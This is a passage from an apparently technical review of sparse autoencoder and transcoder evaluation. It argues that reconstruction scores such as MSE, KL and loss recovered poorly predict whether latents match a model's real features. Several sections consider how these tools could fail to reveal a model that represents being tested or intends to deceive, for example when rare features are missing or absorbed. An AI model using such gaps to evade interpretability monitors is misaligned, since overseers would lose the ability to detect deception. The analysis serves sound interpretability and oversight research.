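Gao and colleagues also found evidence for squared error. When they changed only the size of an SAE, keeping the number of active latents fixed, the rise in loss and the KL both followed a smooth curve as MSE fell. But SAEs with different activation functions (the rule that decides which latents are active) could have the same MSE and different effects on the loss. Squared error worked best for comparing SAEs of the same type, as it did for comparing images with the same kind of damage.

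### What loss misses

Loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Suppose a model gives that token a probability of 0.5 and two alternatives 0.4 and 0.1. If the reconstruction swaps the probabilities of the alternatives, the loss stays the same. The KL divergence depends on changes in every token's probability, so it is 0.3 × log 4, or about 0.42.

Over a large text, the alternatives will sometimes be the token that comes next, so average loss reflects some of these changes. If every token came up exactly as often as the model predicted, the average rise in loss would equal the average KL. The two differ because the model's predictions are sometimes wrong, and a faulty reconstruction can improve them by accident. In the average loss, these improvements can cancel out damage elsewhere. This can't happen with KL, because any change from the original prediction adds to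 the average. An overseer wants to understand the model as it is, including its mistakes, so KL is usually the better choice.

An average KL can hide rare failures. If one tool has a KL of 0.02 at every token, and another has a KL of 0.01 at most tokens but 5 at one token in a thousand, the second has the better average, 0.015, despite severely distorting the model's prediction at the rare tokens. The average would not reveal this failure even if those tokens determined whether the model's output was deceptive. Lee and Heimersheim acknowledge that relying on the mean may oversimplify their results, since the pattern was less clear for individual tokens.

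KL also compares only the model's next-token predictions. A model may represent that someone is testing it and still behave as it would have otherwise. A reconstruction could then lose the information the overseer wanted and still have a KL near zero. The same can happen with a hidden aim that affects behaviour only in situations missing from the test text.

### A reconstruction that predicts better than the original

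The two behavioural scores can move in opposite directions. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on activations from several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Most SAEs use one fixed layer, but ScopeSAE picks a layer for each token, using gradients to estimate where the activation contributes most to predicting the next token.

The table compares it with a standard SAE, and both have 64 active latents. Zeng and colleagues divide the MSE by a baseline. Only the ratio between the KL values matters here.

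| | Standard SAE | ScopeSAE | ScopeSAE, retrained to lower KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised MSE | 0.13 | 0.24 | – |
| KL divergence | 109 | 495 | 98 |
| Change in loss | +0.10 | −0.20 | +0.07 |

ScopeSAE's reconstructions were much worse than the standard SAE's by MSE and KL. But the model's loss was lower with them than with its own activations, so loss recovered was 1.03, above the supposed maximum of 1.

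The method used the true next token to choose the layer, so the improvement could have come from leaking the answer. When Zeng and colleagues used the model's own top prediction instead, the loss still fell by about 0.21. They attribute the improvement to what the SAE leaves out. The errors were nearly at right angles to the gradient, the direction in which a small change affects the prediction most. When they added the part of the error at right angles to the gradient back to the reconstruction, the loss rose by 0.33.

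To a linear approximation, a change at right angles to the gradient does not affect the loss. The loss rose by 0.33, so the errors were too large for that approximation, and the model was using the "irrelevant" part of the activation in some way, even if it made the predictions worse.

Zeng and colleagues argue that the high KL reflects sharper predictions, not a poor reconstruction. That may help someone who wants better predictions, but an overseer needs a copy that keeps the model's faults. When the researchers retrained the decoder to match the model's original predictions, KL fell by four fifths and the improvement in loss disappeared. The retrained version is more faithful to the model and scores better on KL, but it scores worse on loss.

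### Training SAEs on the model's predictions

Researchers can train an SAE on KL divergence instead of squared error, as Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They ran each reconstruction through the rest of GPT-2 small and adjusted the SAE, but not the model, to bring the final predictions closer to the original ones. With the same number of active latents, their SAE increased the model's loss less than 45% as much as an SAE trained on squared error did.

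An SAE of this kind might lead the model to the right prediction only because a later layer responds to a pattern in the reconstruction that the model doesn't normally produce. Braun and colleagues therefore also trained a variant that had to match the original activations at all later layers. The table compares three of their SAEs with similar losses.

| Training target | Active latents per token | Rise in loss | Later activations close to the original | Similar latents in repeated runs |
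|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error at the SAE's layer | 69.4 | 0.145 | Yes | Yes |
| KL | 27.5 | 0.144 | No | No |
| KL and squared error at later layers | 36.8 | 0.125 | Yes | Yes |

The SAE trained on KL alone needed far fewer latents, but its reconstructions led to different activations in later layers. Retraining it from a different random seed produced quite different latents. Many different dictionaries can evidently produce the same predictions, so matching the predictions is weak evidence that a dictionary describes how the model made them. The third SAE kept most of the gain and avoided both problems, but took longer to train.

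Braun and colleagues considered whether training directly on a measure of quality would make it a less reliable measure. They argued that interpretability should aim to explain more of a network's performance anyway. SAEs trained this way had better behavioural scores for the whole reconstruction, but Lee and Heimersheim found that pushing activations along these SAEs' individual latents did not change GPT-2's predictions more than pushing them along the latents of ordinary SAEs. Of the three SAEs, the one trained on KL alone had the latents with the least effect.

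Most of the gain is also easy to get. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error as usual and added KL only for the last 25 million tokens. This cut the rise in loss by 20% to 50%, about as much as training on KL throughout. Small corrections to the model or the SAE captured much of the gain, and combining them with the KL training added little. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share an error that is easy to correct. A much better loss may therefore reflect a small adjustment to the output, with little change in what the SAE has learned. Other tests of the adjusted SAEs gave mixed results.

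### Scores for attribution graphs

So far, each tool has replaced one activation at one layer. To trace how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, researchers have to replace parts of many layers at once. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate a computation instead of copying an activation. A transcoder reads the input to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and predicts the MLP's output from a few active latents. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs.

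A replacement model, which uses the transcoder's output in place of every MLP, had the same most likely next token as the original 18-layer model on 50% of test prompts. The researchers left out prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it. The transcoder's normalised error was only about 11.5% on average, but errors at one layer feed into the next, which partly explains the low match rate.

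To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then add the missing errors back in, so that the output matches exactly. They draw an attribution graph whose nodes are the input tokens, active latents, errors and possible outputs, and whose edges show how much each node contributes to the next. An exact match is now guaranteed, so the researchers need another way to tell how much the latents explain. They use two scores:

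- The completeness score is the share of the input to each node that comes from latents or tokens instead of errors. It gives more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.
- The replacement score is the share of all influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens without passing through an error.

The difference matters most on long paths. If 80% of every node's input comes from latents or tokens, completeness is 0.8 whatever the length of the path. But only 0.8³, or 51%, of the influence can be traced back through three steps. Ameisen and colleagues give these values for example graphs made with cross-layer transcoders and with a separate transcoder for each layer:

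| | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length | Completeness to the power of path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 | 0.60 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 | 0.40 |

The rough calculation in the last column comes close to the reported replacement scores, though some of the agreement may be luck because the path lengths come from a different prompt. The calculation suggests that cross-layer transcoders score higher on replacement mainly because their paths are shorter, and only slightly because they explain more at each step.

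Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may not show how the model works. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version had a chain of seven steps, all involving latents for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version merged into latents at layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler graph misrepresents the original model if that model repeats this computation layer after layer.

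Typical scores can look high. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training these transcoders, reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on two small models, with 70% to 80% of the variance explained. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) tested how the two scores respond to an outdated transcoder by changing one fact stored in a model and still using the transcoder trained on the original version. For prompts about the changed fact, the typical replacement score fell by about 0.3, but completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed noticeably for prompts about other facts. An overseer who checked only completeness, or averaged over ordinary prompts, could easily have missed that the transcoder was out of date.

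When tools of the same kind are compared, the one that reconstructs better can also produce more complete graphs. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, compared four designs of cross-layer transcoder on a Qwen model. Their own design shares a fixed number of active latents among all the layers, so layers that are hard to reconstruct can use more. It left 27% of the variance unexplained, against 28% to 32% for the others, and also had higher replacement and completeness scores.

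Despite its name, the replacement score does not test whether the transcoders can replace the MLPs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore groups it with reconstruction scores, and uses KL and agreement on the top token to judge the replacement model as a whole. The paper also requires that a change inside the replacement model have the same effect as the same change in the original.

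Ameisen and colleagues ran such a test on the version with the errors added back in. They changed activations in both that version and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences then grew considerably from layer to layer. Larger dictionaries had better reconstruction and replacement scores but did slightly worse on this test.

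## Rebuilding an activation without finding its parts

Loss and KL divergence measure how well an SAE rebuilds an activation as a whole, but people who use an SAE mostly work with one latent at a time. They label it, note when it is active, and sometimes change its strength to see how the model responds. This tells them about the model only if the latent matches a feature that the model represents, and an SAE can rebuild activations well with latents that match no such feature.

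### Feature recovery

SAE research usually assumes that an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by a strength. Feature recovery is the extent to which an SAE's latents match those features. Korznikov and colleagues measure it by comparing each true feature direction fᵢ with the direction dⱼ of every latent and keeping the best match:

recovery of fᵢ = max over j of cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

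A value of 1 means that some latent points in exactly the same direction as the feature. Researchers can then choose a threshold, such as 0.8, and count the features that score above it. They can do this only with synthetic data, where they know the true features.

Latents can reconstruct an activation perfectly without matching the features that make it up. Suppose an activation is (6, 0), and its only feature points along (1, 0). A latent in that direction rebuilds the activation with a strength of 6. Two latents that point along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also rebuild it, with a strength of 5 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Neither matches the feature, and many other pairs would work too. Delisle and Tan prove that a TopK SAE, which limits only the number of active latents, has infinitely many exact ways to rebuild a signal that lies along one direction. A penalty on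 total strength would favour the correct latent here, because its strength of 6 is less than the pair's total of 10.

A latent can also have the right direction but be active at the wrong times. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* distinguishes finding a feature's direction from finding when it is active, and concludes that in general neither implies the other. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that the decoder can hold the right direction for a latent while the encoder, which activates only a few latents at a time, nearly always activates others instead. An overseer watching such a latent would nearly always miss the feature when it was present.

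Even a correct dictionary can leave doubt about which features are present. If it contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (0.6, 0.8) could come from the third feature alone or from the first two together. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* makes the general point that exact reconstruction with the right dictionary does not guarantee the right latent strengths.

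### Tests with known features

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each synthetic activation by adding up about 20 of them. They gave their SAEs 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time, to match the true numbers. They compared four designs:

- TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each activation.
- BatchTopK keeps the strongest latents across a batch, so some activations get more than others.
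- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold.
- Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so that a small part of the dictionary also has to work on its own.

In the simplest version, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of them (3 of 3,200 features for BatchTopK).

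In a more realistic version, the most common features were active in about 1 in 16 activations and the rarest in about 1 in 316,000. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered only 7% to 9%.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit, which leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they found no such advantage on real activations. Their synthetic features were also independent of each other, unlike those in language, so they ran the same designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic test with correlated features. The table gives explained variance and, in brackets, the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent.

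| | 20 active latents | 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 (0.644) | 0.947 (0.825) |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 (0.441) | 0.889 (0.499) |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 (0.322) | 0.891 (0.489) |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 (0.309) | 0.840 (0.375) |

On this test, explained variance was a fair guide to feature recovery only when designs had the same number of active latents. With 20 active latents, ranking the four designs by explained variance gave the same order as ranking them by recovery. With 100, the rankings differed only in the order of two nearly tied designs. But BatchTopK with 100 active latents explained about as much variance as TopK with 20, even though its latents matched the features much less closely.

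In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) reports a more extreme case. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, and the SAEs used an older design that penalises the total strength of the latents. Across 200 training runs with ten settings, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but at a strict threshold of 0.95, no setting matched more than 3.6% of the features on average. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference.

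These SAEs were not very sparse, however. Their latents were active 10 to 28 times as often as the true features. In several settings, nearly half of the 256 latents were active at once, and 64 independent directions are enough to rebuild any 64-dimensional vector. The result is a reason not to rely on the reconstruction score alone, but it is weaker evidence about SAEs with few active latents.

### Why SAEs find common features first

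In the version of the experiment with unequal frequencies, Korznikov and colleagues found that the SAEs recovered almost only the most common features. Squared error explains this because, if features are independent and have similar strengths, leaving one out adds error roughly in proportion to how often it is active. Omitting a feature that is active once in 100 tokens adds about 1,000 times as much error as omitting one that is active once in 100,000.

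Given the range of feature frequencies in this experiment, the most common 8% of features should account for about 55% of the variance and the rarest half for less than 1%. Training for reconstruction therefore gives little incentive to learn the rare features, because an SAE could miss all 1,600 in the rarest half and still explain over 99% of the variance.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a more general version in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, that the SAE has a suitable number of active latents, and that no two features always occur together. Under these conditions, a dictionary too small for all the features recovers the most common ones, and a larger dictionary also recovers some rarer ones.

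This is a problem for an overseer if the features that matter are rare. When a model processes ordinary text, it may rarely represent that someone is testing it or that it is about to deceive a user. An SAE trained on such text would therefore reduce its loss very little by using a latent for either feature. If the SAE has no latent for deception, that is only weak evidence that the model has no such feature.

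The theorem also suggests two remedies, a larger dictionary and training data in which the relevant situations are common. Peng and colleagues found some support for both in two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the latents in 4,000-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,000 latents. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents. This is more stability than many researchers expected, but two SAEs can share a latent that corresponds to no feature.

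### Too few active latents

An SAE can also learn the wrong directions because it is too sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that if an SAE has fewer active latents than the model has active features, mixing correlated features improves its reconstruction.

Suppose a model's activations contain two features that usually occur together. One adds (1, 0) when the text is about programming, and the other adds (0, 1) when the model represents the situation as a test. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per token. The correct dictionary has one latent for each feature. A mixed dictionary keeps the programming latent but replaces the test latent with one that points halfway between the two features, along (0.71, 0.71).

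| Features present | Share of tokens | Squared error, correct dictionary | Squared error, mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| Programming only | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Test only | 10% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The total variance is 0.5, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.2 for the correct dictionary and 0.9 for the mixed one. But the mixed dictionary has no latent for tests. When the model represents a test unrelated to programming, the reconstruction has a weaker test signal and a programming signal that was not in the original activation.

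If the SAE can use two latents per token, the correct dictionary has no error. The mixed dictionary still gets test-only tokens wrong, because it would need to subtract the programming component and latent strengths cannot be negative.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same in larger experiments. They made synthetic data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an SAE with 5 active latents. Its mean squared error (MSE) was 2.73, while an SAE with the true features as its dictionary and the same limit of 5 active latents did worse, with an MSE of 4.88. In a smaller experiment, they started an SAE at the correct solution but allowed slightly too few active latents, and training moved it away from that solution.

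Features that rarely occur together cause a similar problem, because a latent for one includes a negative component of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of Harry Potter. When too many latents were active, some also mixed features, though many were still correct.

Researchers commonly compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction against the number of active latents and preferring the design that reconstructs better at each number. When few latents are active, this method would lead them to reject a perfect dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the number of active latents by measuring how much latents overlap with arbitrary activations. If each latent matches a single feature, most latents should overlap little with an arbitrary activation, so a large overlap suggests that latents are mixing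 features. In synthetic data, the measure was lowest at the true number. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, it gave roughly the number at which individual latents were best at identifying concepts. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too few active latents.

This cannot explain the failures that Korznikov and colleagues found in their main synthetic experiments, where the number of active latents was right and the features were uncorrelated.

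### Feature absorption

If a test never occurred without programming in the example above, the row for "test only" would disappear and the mixed dictionary would have no error. It would also use only one active latent where the correct dictionary uses two, so any pressure towards sparsity would favour it.

David Chanin and colleagues identified the standard case of feature absorption, which Plascencia describes. Every dog is an animal, so an SAE may learn one latent for dogs and another for animals except dogs. The dog latent has absorbed the animal direction. Someone who looked at typical examples for the other latent would see cats, horses and birds, label it "animal", and not notice that it doesn't activate for dogs.

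A latent for deception could have the same kind of gap. If a more specific latent covered lies about test results, the general latent could fail to activate on those lies. A monitor that tracked only the general latent would miss them, and the reconstruction score would not drop because the reconstruction would be just as good.

It is less clear how often absorption happens in practice and whether scale fixes it. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* argues that the reconstruction objective can itself favour absorption, so better training would not remove it. Plascencia, however, looked for latents that merged two features and found none in the 200 runs, even when every feature belonged to a pair like animal and dog; the SAEs had failed in a different way. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about scale. On three hierarchies, including one of places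 and one of species, they found that SAEs recovered both general and specific concepts best at or near the largest size tested. In some cases, a general concept faded as the dictionary grew and then returned.

### SAEs with random parts

To test SAEs on real activations without knowing the true features, Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE scores if it cannot learn some of its parts. They made three restricted versions of each SAE:

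- one with random decoder directions that never change
- one with a random encoder that never changes, so that training can adjust only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents become active
- one in which each decoder direction starts at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on explained variance, interpretability, probing and editing. To test interpretability, they had one language model describe a latent from passages that activated it, and another use the description to predict which of 100 new passages would activate it. For probing, they picked the single latent that best separated examples with a concept, such as positive sentiment, from examples without it. For editing, they changed latents to alter one fact and leave others alone, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but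 still say that Parisians speak French.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on Gemma 2 2B. Guessing would score 0.5 on interpretability and probing.

| | Explained variance | Interpretability | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
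| Random encoder | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. However, their main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline came close to the trained SAEs on all four. The scale also makes some gaps look small. On probing, the SAE whose decoder stayed near its random start scored 0.06 points lower than the trained SAE, which is more than a quarter of the trained SAE's lead over guessing.

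The training runs give some reason to suspect that SAEs learn little. One SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions had barely moved by then. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that much of an SAE's success comes from small adjustments to a very large random dictionary.

But the restricted SAEs still learned a good deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any feature at right angles to that start. Two random directions in this model's space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is far above chance. The SAE with a random decoder had a trained encoder, and the encoder alone determines when a latent is active. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when latents are active, so this baseline could do well on them because of what its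 encoder learned.

There is stronger evidence that the tests are weak. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will track a concept by accident, which helps explain why even a random encoder scored 0.64 on probing. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one baseline SAE had an explained variance of zero and did no better than chance on probing, but it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The gap between the broken SAE and the working one is too small for the editing test to show much about either.

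Explained variance separated the trained SAEs from the baselines better than probing or editing did. In significance tests based on three training runs, the trained SAEs were better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, but in only 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. So reconstruction does depend on what an SAE has learned, but the synthetic results show that it can improve without the SAE finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

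### SAEs trained on random models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model rather than the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced their weights with random numbers of similar size, and trained SAEs on the activations. These randomised models had no learned concepts for the SAEs to find.

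In many settings, the SAEs had similar explained variance and interpretability scores whether the model was trained or random. Interpretability differed more in the smallest models than in larger ones. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word. Interpretability scores fell to about chance, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure.

A likely reason is that text has structure of its own. Each word is rare, and even a random network gives it a similar activation each time. An SAE can learn a latent for "Tuesday" from such activations, and a language model can describe that latent accurately. But the latent reflects the input, not anything the model has learned to compute.

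Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract ideas, while in random models latents responded to only one or a few tokens even in later layers. Neither the reconstruction score nor the average interpretability score showed whether an SAE had any abstract latents, which are the kind an overseer is mostly interested in.

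### Different runs, different latents

If SAEs found a model's true features, two SAEs trained on the same data should find the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differ only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. In SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than an older design that penalises the total strength of the latents' activations, although TopK had recovered the most features in synthetic data.

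In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent from one SAE had a close match in the others. The average was about 75%, but most latents recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned fragments of words. Removing unstable latents did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones.

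Together, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle. Any two different directions in the circle's plane are enough to describe that plane. Two SAEs could learn different pairs that both describe it correctly, though neither pair would be the model's own. In such cases, an overseer should trust a group of latents more than any one of them.

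Delisle and Tan found that the latents that seem most important can be the least reproducible. They ranked latents by how much deleting each one raised the model's loss. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. This happened because each run used a different set of slanted latents to rebuild the dominant direction described in the previous section.

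The example of (6, 0) shows why these latents seem important. Deleting one of the two slanted latents leaves (3, 4) or (3, −4), which is off by 4 in a direction where the activation was 0. In four models, deleting only this sideways part of a latent did 88% to 100% as much damage as deleting the whole latent. An overseer who started with the latents that seem most important would be studying artifacts of training.

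Slanted latents make up only about 1% of the dictionary, and across all latents, Delisle and Tan found that important ones recurred slightly more often. This is compatible with the result of Gerasimov and colleagues. The problem is also easy to reduce. On GPT-2, a penalty on total strength raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%. Although this was a large improvement in the dictionary, the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%.

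Runs can agree on a latent that is wrong, because they may all make the same mistake. For instance, a training objective that favours absorption does so whatever the seed. But disagreement between runs is a clear warning, and Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should report consistency alongside reconstruction.

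### When to stop training

Some of the disagreement between runs comes from stopping training too early. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a small model that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction loss stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, but agreement between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 and levelled off at an average similarity of 0.73, about 2.4 times the value for random dictionaries. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that after short training, reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between runs was within 1.5% of the value for random directions.

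In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they varied the amount of training data. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already close to the full-data SAE's at 5 million tokens and very close at 25 million. But at 5 million tokens, only 2% of latents had a strict match in the full-data SAE, rising to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

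Looser matches can be misleading. In one pair with moderate similarity, the latent from the smaller run responded to medical terms, and the other responded to mathematical expressions and code. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data leads to the same latents only if the training objective has a single best dictionary and training finds it. If several dictionaries are equally good, two SAEs can both reach the lowest possible error and still learn different latents.

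An engineer who ends training when the reconstruction score levels off may do so long before the latents have stopped changing. This matters little if the engineer only needs good reconstructions, but an overseer who wants to rely on a particular latent should check whether it still appears after further training and with a new seed.

### Concepts that do not fit the design

Longer training cannot help if the SAE's design rules out the right answer. In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that each design assumes a particular geometry of concepts and tends to miss concepts that do not fit it.

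A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary. This works if such a boundary separates a concept's activations from all others, but not if they form a cluster surrounded by other clusters. In a TopK SAE, a latent is active where it is among the strongest, a region that is roughly a wedge of directions. Two concepts in the same direction but at different distances from the origin would fall into the same wedge. TopK also gives every activation the same number of latents, although some concepts may need one dimension and others many.

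In synthetic data with such clusters, Hindupur and colleagues found that no ReLU or JumpReLU latent picked out a concept that a flat boundary couldn't separate from the rest. TopK SAEs had large errors on concepts with more dimensions than the SAE had active latents. The researchers then built an SAE whose latents respond to an activation's distance from a learned point, so that a latent can cover a compact region. This SAE did better on both problems, and also on a small language model and an image model. The researchers still doubt that one design will suit every case.

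Some of these failures would lower the reconstruction score, as the large TopK errors did, but others might not, because several badly fitting latents can together rebuild a cluster that none of them identifies. An overseer who finds no latent for a concept may therefore learn more by trying a different SAE design than by training a larger SAE of the same design.

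## Whether reconstruction scores rank tools by usefulness

An SAE whose latents don't quite match the model's features may still be good enough for a particular job. Researchers can test this by using SAEs for tasks such as detecting harmful requests or changing what a model writes about. They can then check whether the SAEs that reconstruct best also do the job best, and whether a simpler method does it equally well.

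### Eight measures in SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs on eight measures. The SAEs came in seven designs and three sizes, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and the main comparisons used Gemma 2 2B. Several measures involve a probe, a small classifier trained to detect something from a model's activations.

One measure, loss recovered, is a reconstruction score, which the researchers compare at a given number of active latents. Four others are automated interpretability, sparse probing with one latent or a few, feature absorption (tested on the first letters of words), and RAVEL, a test of editing one fact without changing others. The remaining three test what happens when someone suppresses or deletes latents:

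- Unlearning measures whether suppressing selected latents makes the model worse at questions about dangerous biology but not at other subjects.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biographies in which, say, every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so that it learns gender along with profession. The researchers delete the latents most related to gender and measure how much the probe improves on balanced data.
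- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents most related to one profession. A good SAE should make the probe for that profession worse and leave the probes for other professions alone.

With 40 to 200 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. But TopK and BatchTopK SAEs recovered more of the loss, so anyone choosing a design by reconstruction would have passed over Matryoshka SAEs. Their lead often disappeared above 200 active latents, and on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, they had no advantage on SCR.

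Reconstruction scores did rank the weakest design last. The ReLU SAEs, which penalise the total strength of the latents, recovered the least loss and also did worse than every other design on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP.

Reconstruction scores were a poor guide to dictionary size. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved both loss recovered and automated interpretability, but absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR got worse for most. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary splits a general concept among many narrow latents, so no small group of latents covers it. An SAE of unlimited size could reconstruct perfectly with one active latent at a time by giving every activation its own latent, but it would explain nothing.

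### SAEs against ordinary probes

SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with each other. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares them with the methods a researcher would otherwise use. The team collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

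For each dataset, they first trained probes on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B with five standard methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks. They kept the probe that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the procedure. Because the test data played no part in choosing the probe, the difference between the two test AUCs shows how much a researcher gains from having SAEs available.

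With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average AUC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more when data were scarce or flawed, because a probe built from ready-made concepts has less to learn. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as 5% of the examples, flipped up to half of the labels, and tested probes on text unlike the training text. SAEs gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions.

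Some early results looked better for SAEs until the researchers improved the baselines. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that combining information from all the tokens in a text, instead of using only the last one, raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. A stronger baseline that could also use all the tokens lowered it to 8.7%.

They also compared older and newer SAE designs. The newer ones reconstruct better with the same number of active latents, but any improvement in probing was marginal and not statistically significant. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), fine-tuning an existing SAE into another new design improved its reconstruction, but probing accuracy on eight tasks only went from 93.69% to 93.71%. The paper presents the probing result only as a check that the latents had not become worse.

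Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. The team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, partly because of this result.

One reader of the *Takeaways* post objected that even an ideal SAE might do worse than an ordinary probe in such a comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues used the same layer for every task, and the model may not represent every concept at that layer as a simple direction. An ordinary probe can still do fairly well by combining many weakly related directions, while an SAE probe is limited to a few latents. This is a good reason not to treat the probing results as conclusive about how well SAEs describe a model.

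But the objection can't explain the whole gap. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used synthetic activations made from 16,384 known features, so every concept tested was a direction in the data. Logistic regression detected the features with an average F1 score of 0.97, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. The best SAEs reached about 0.88.

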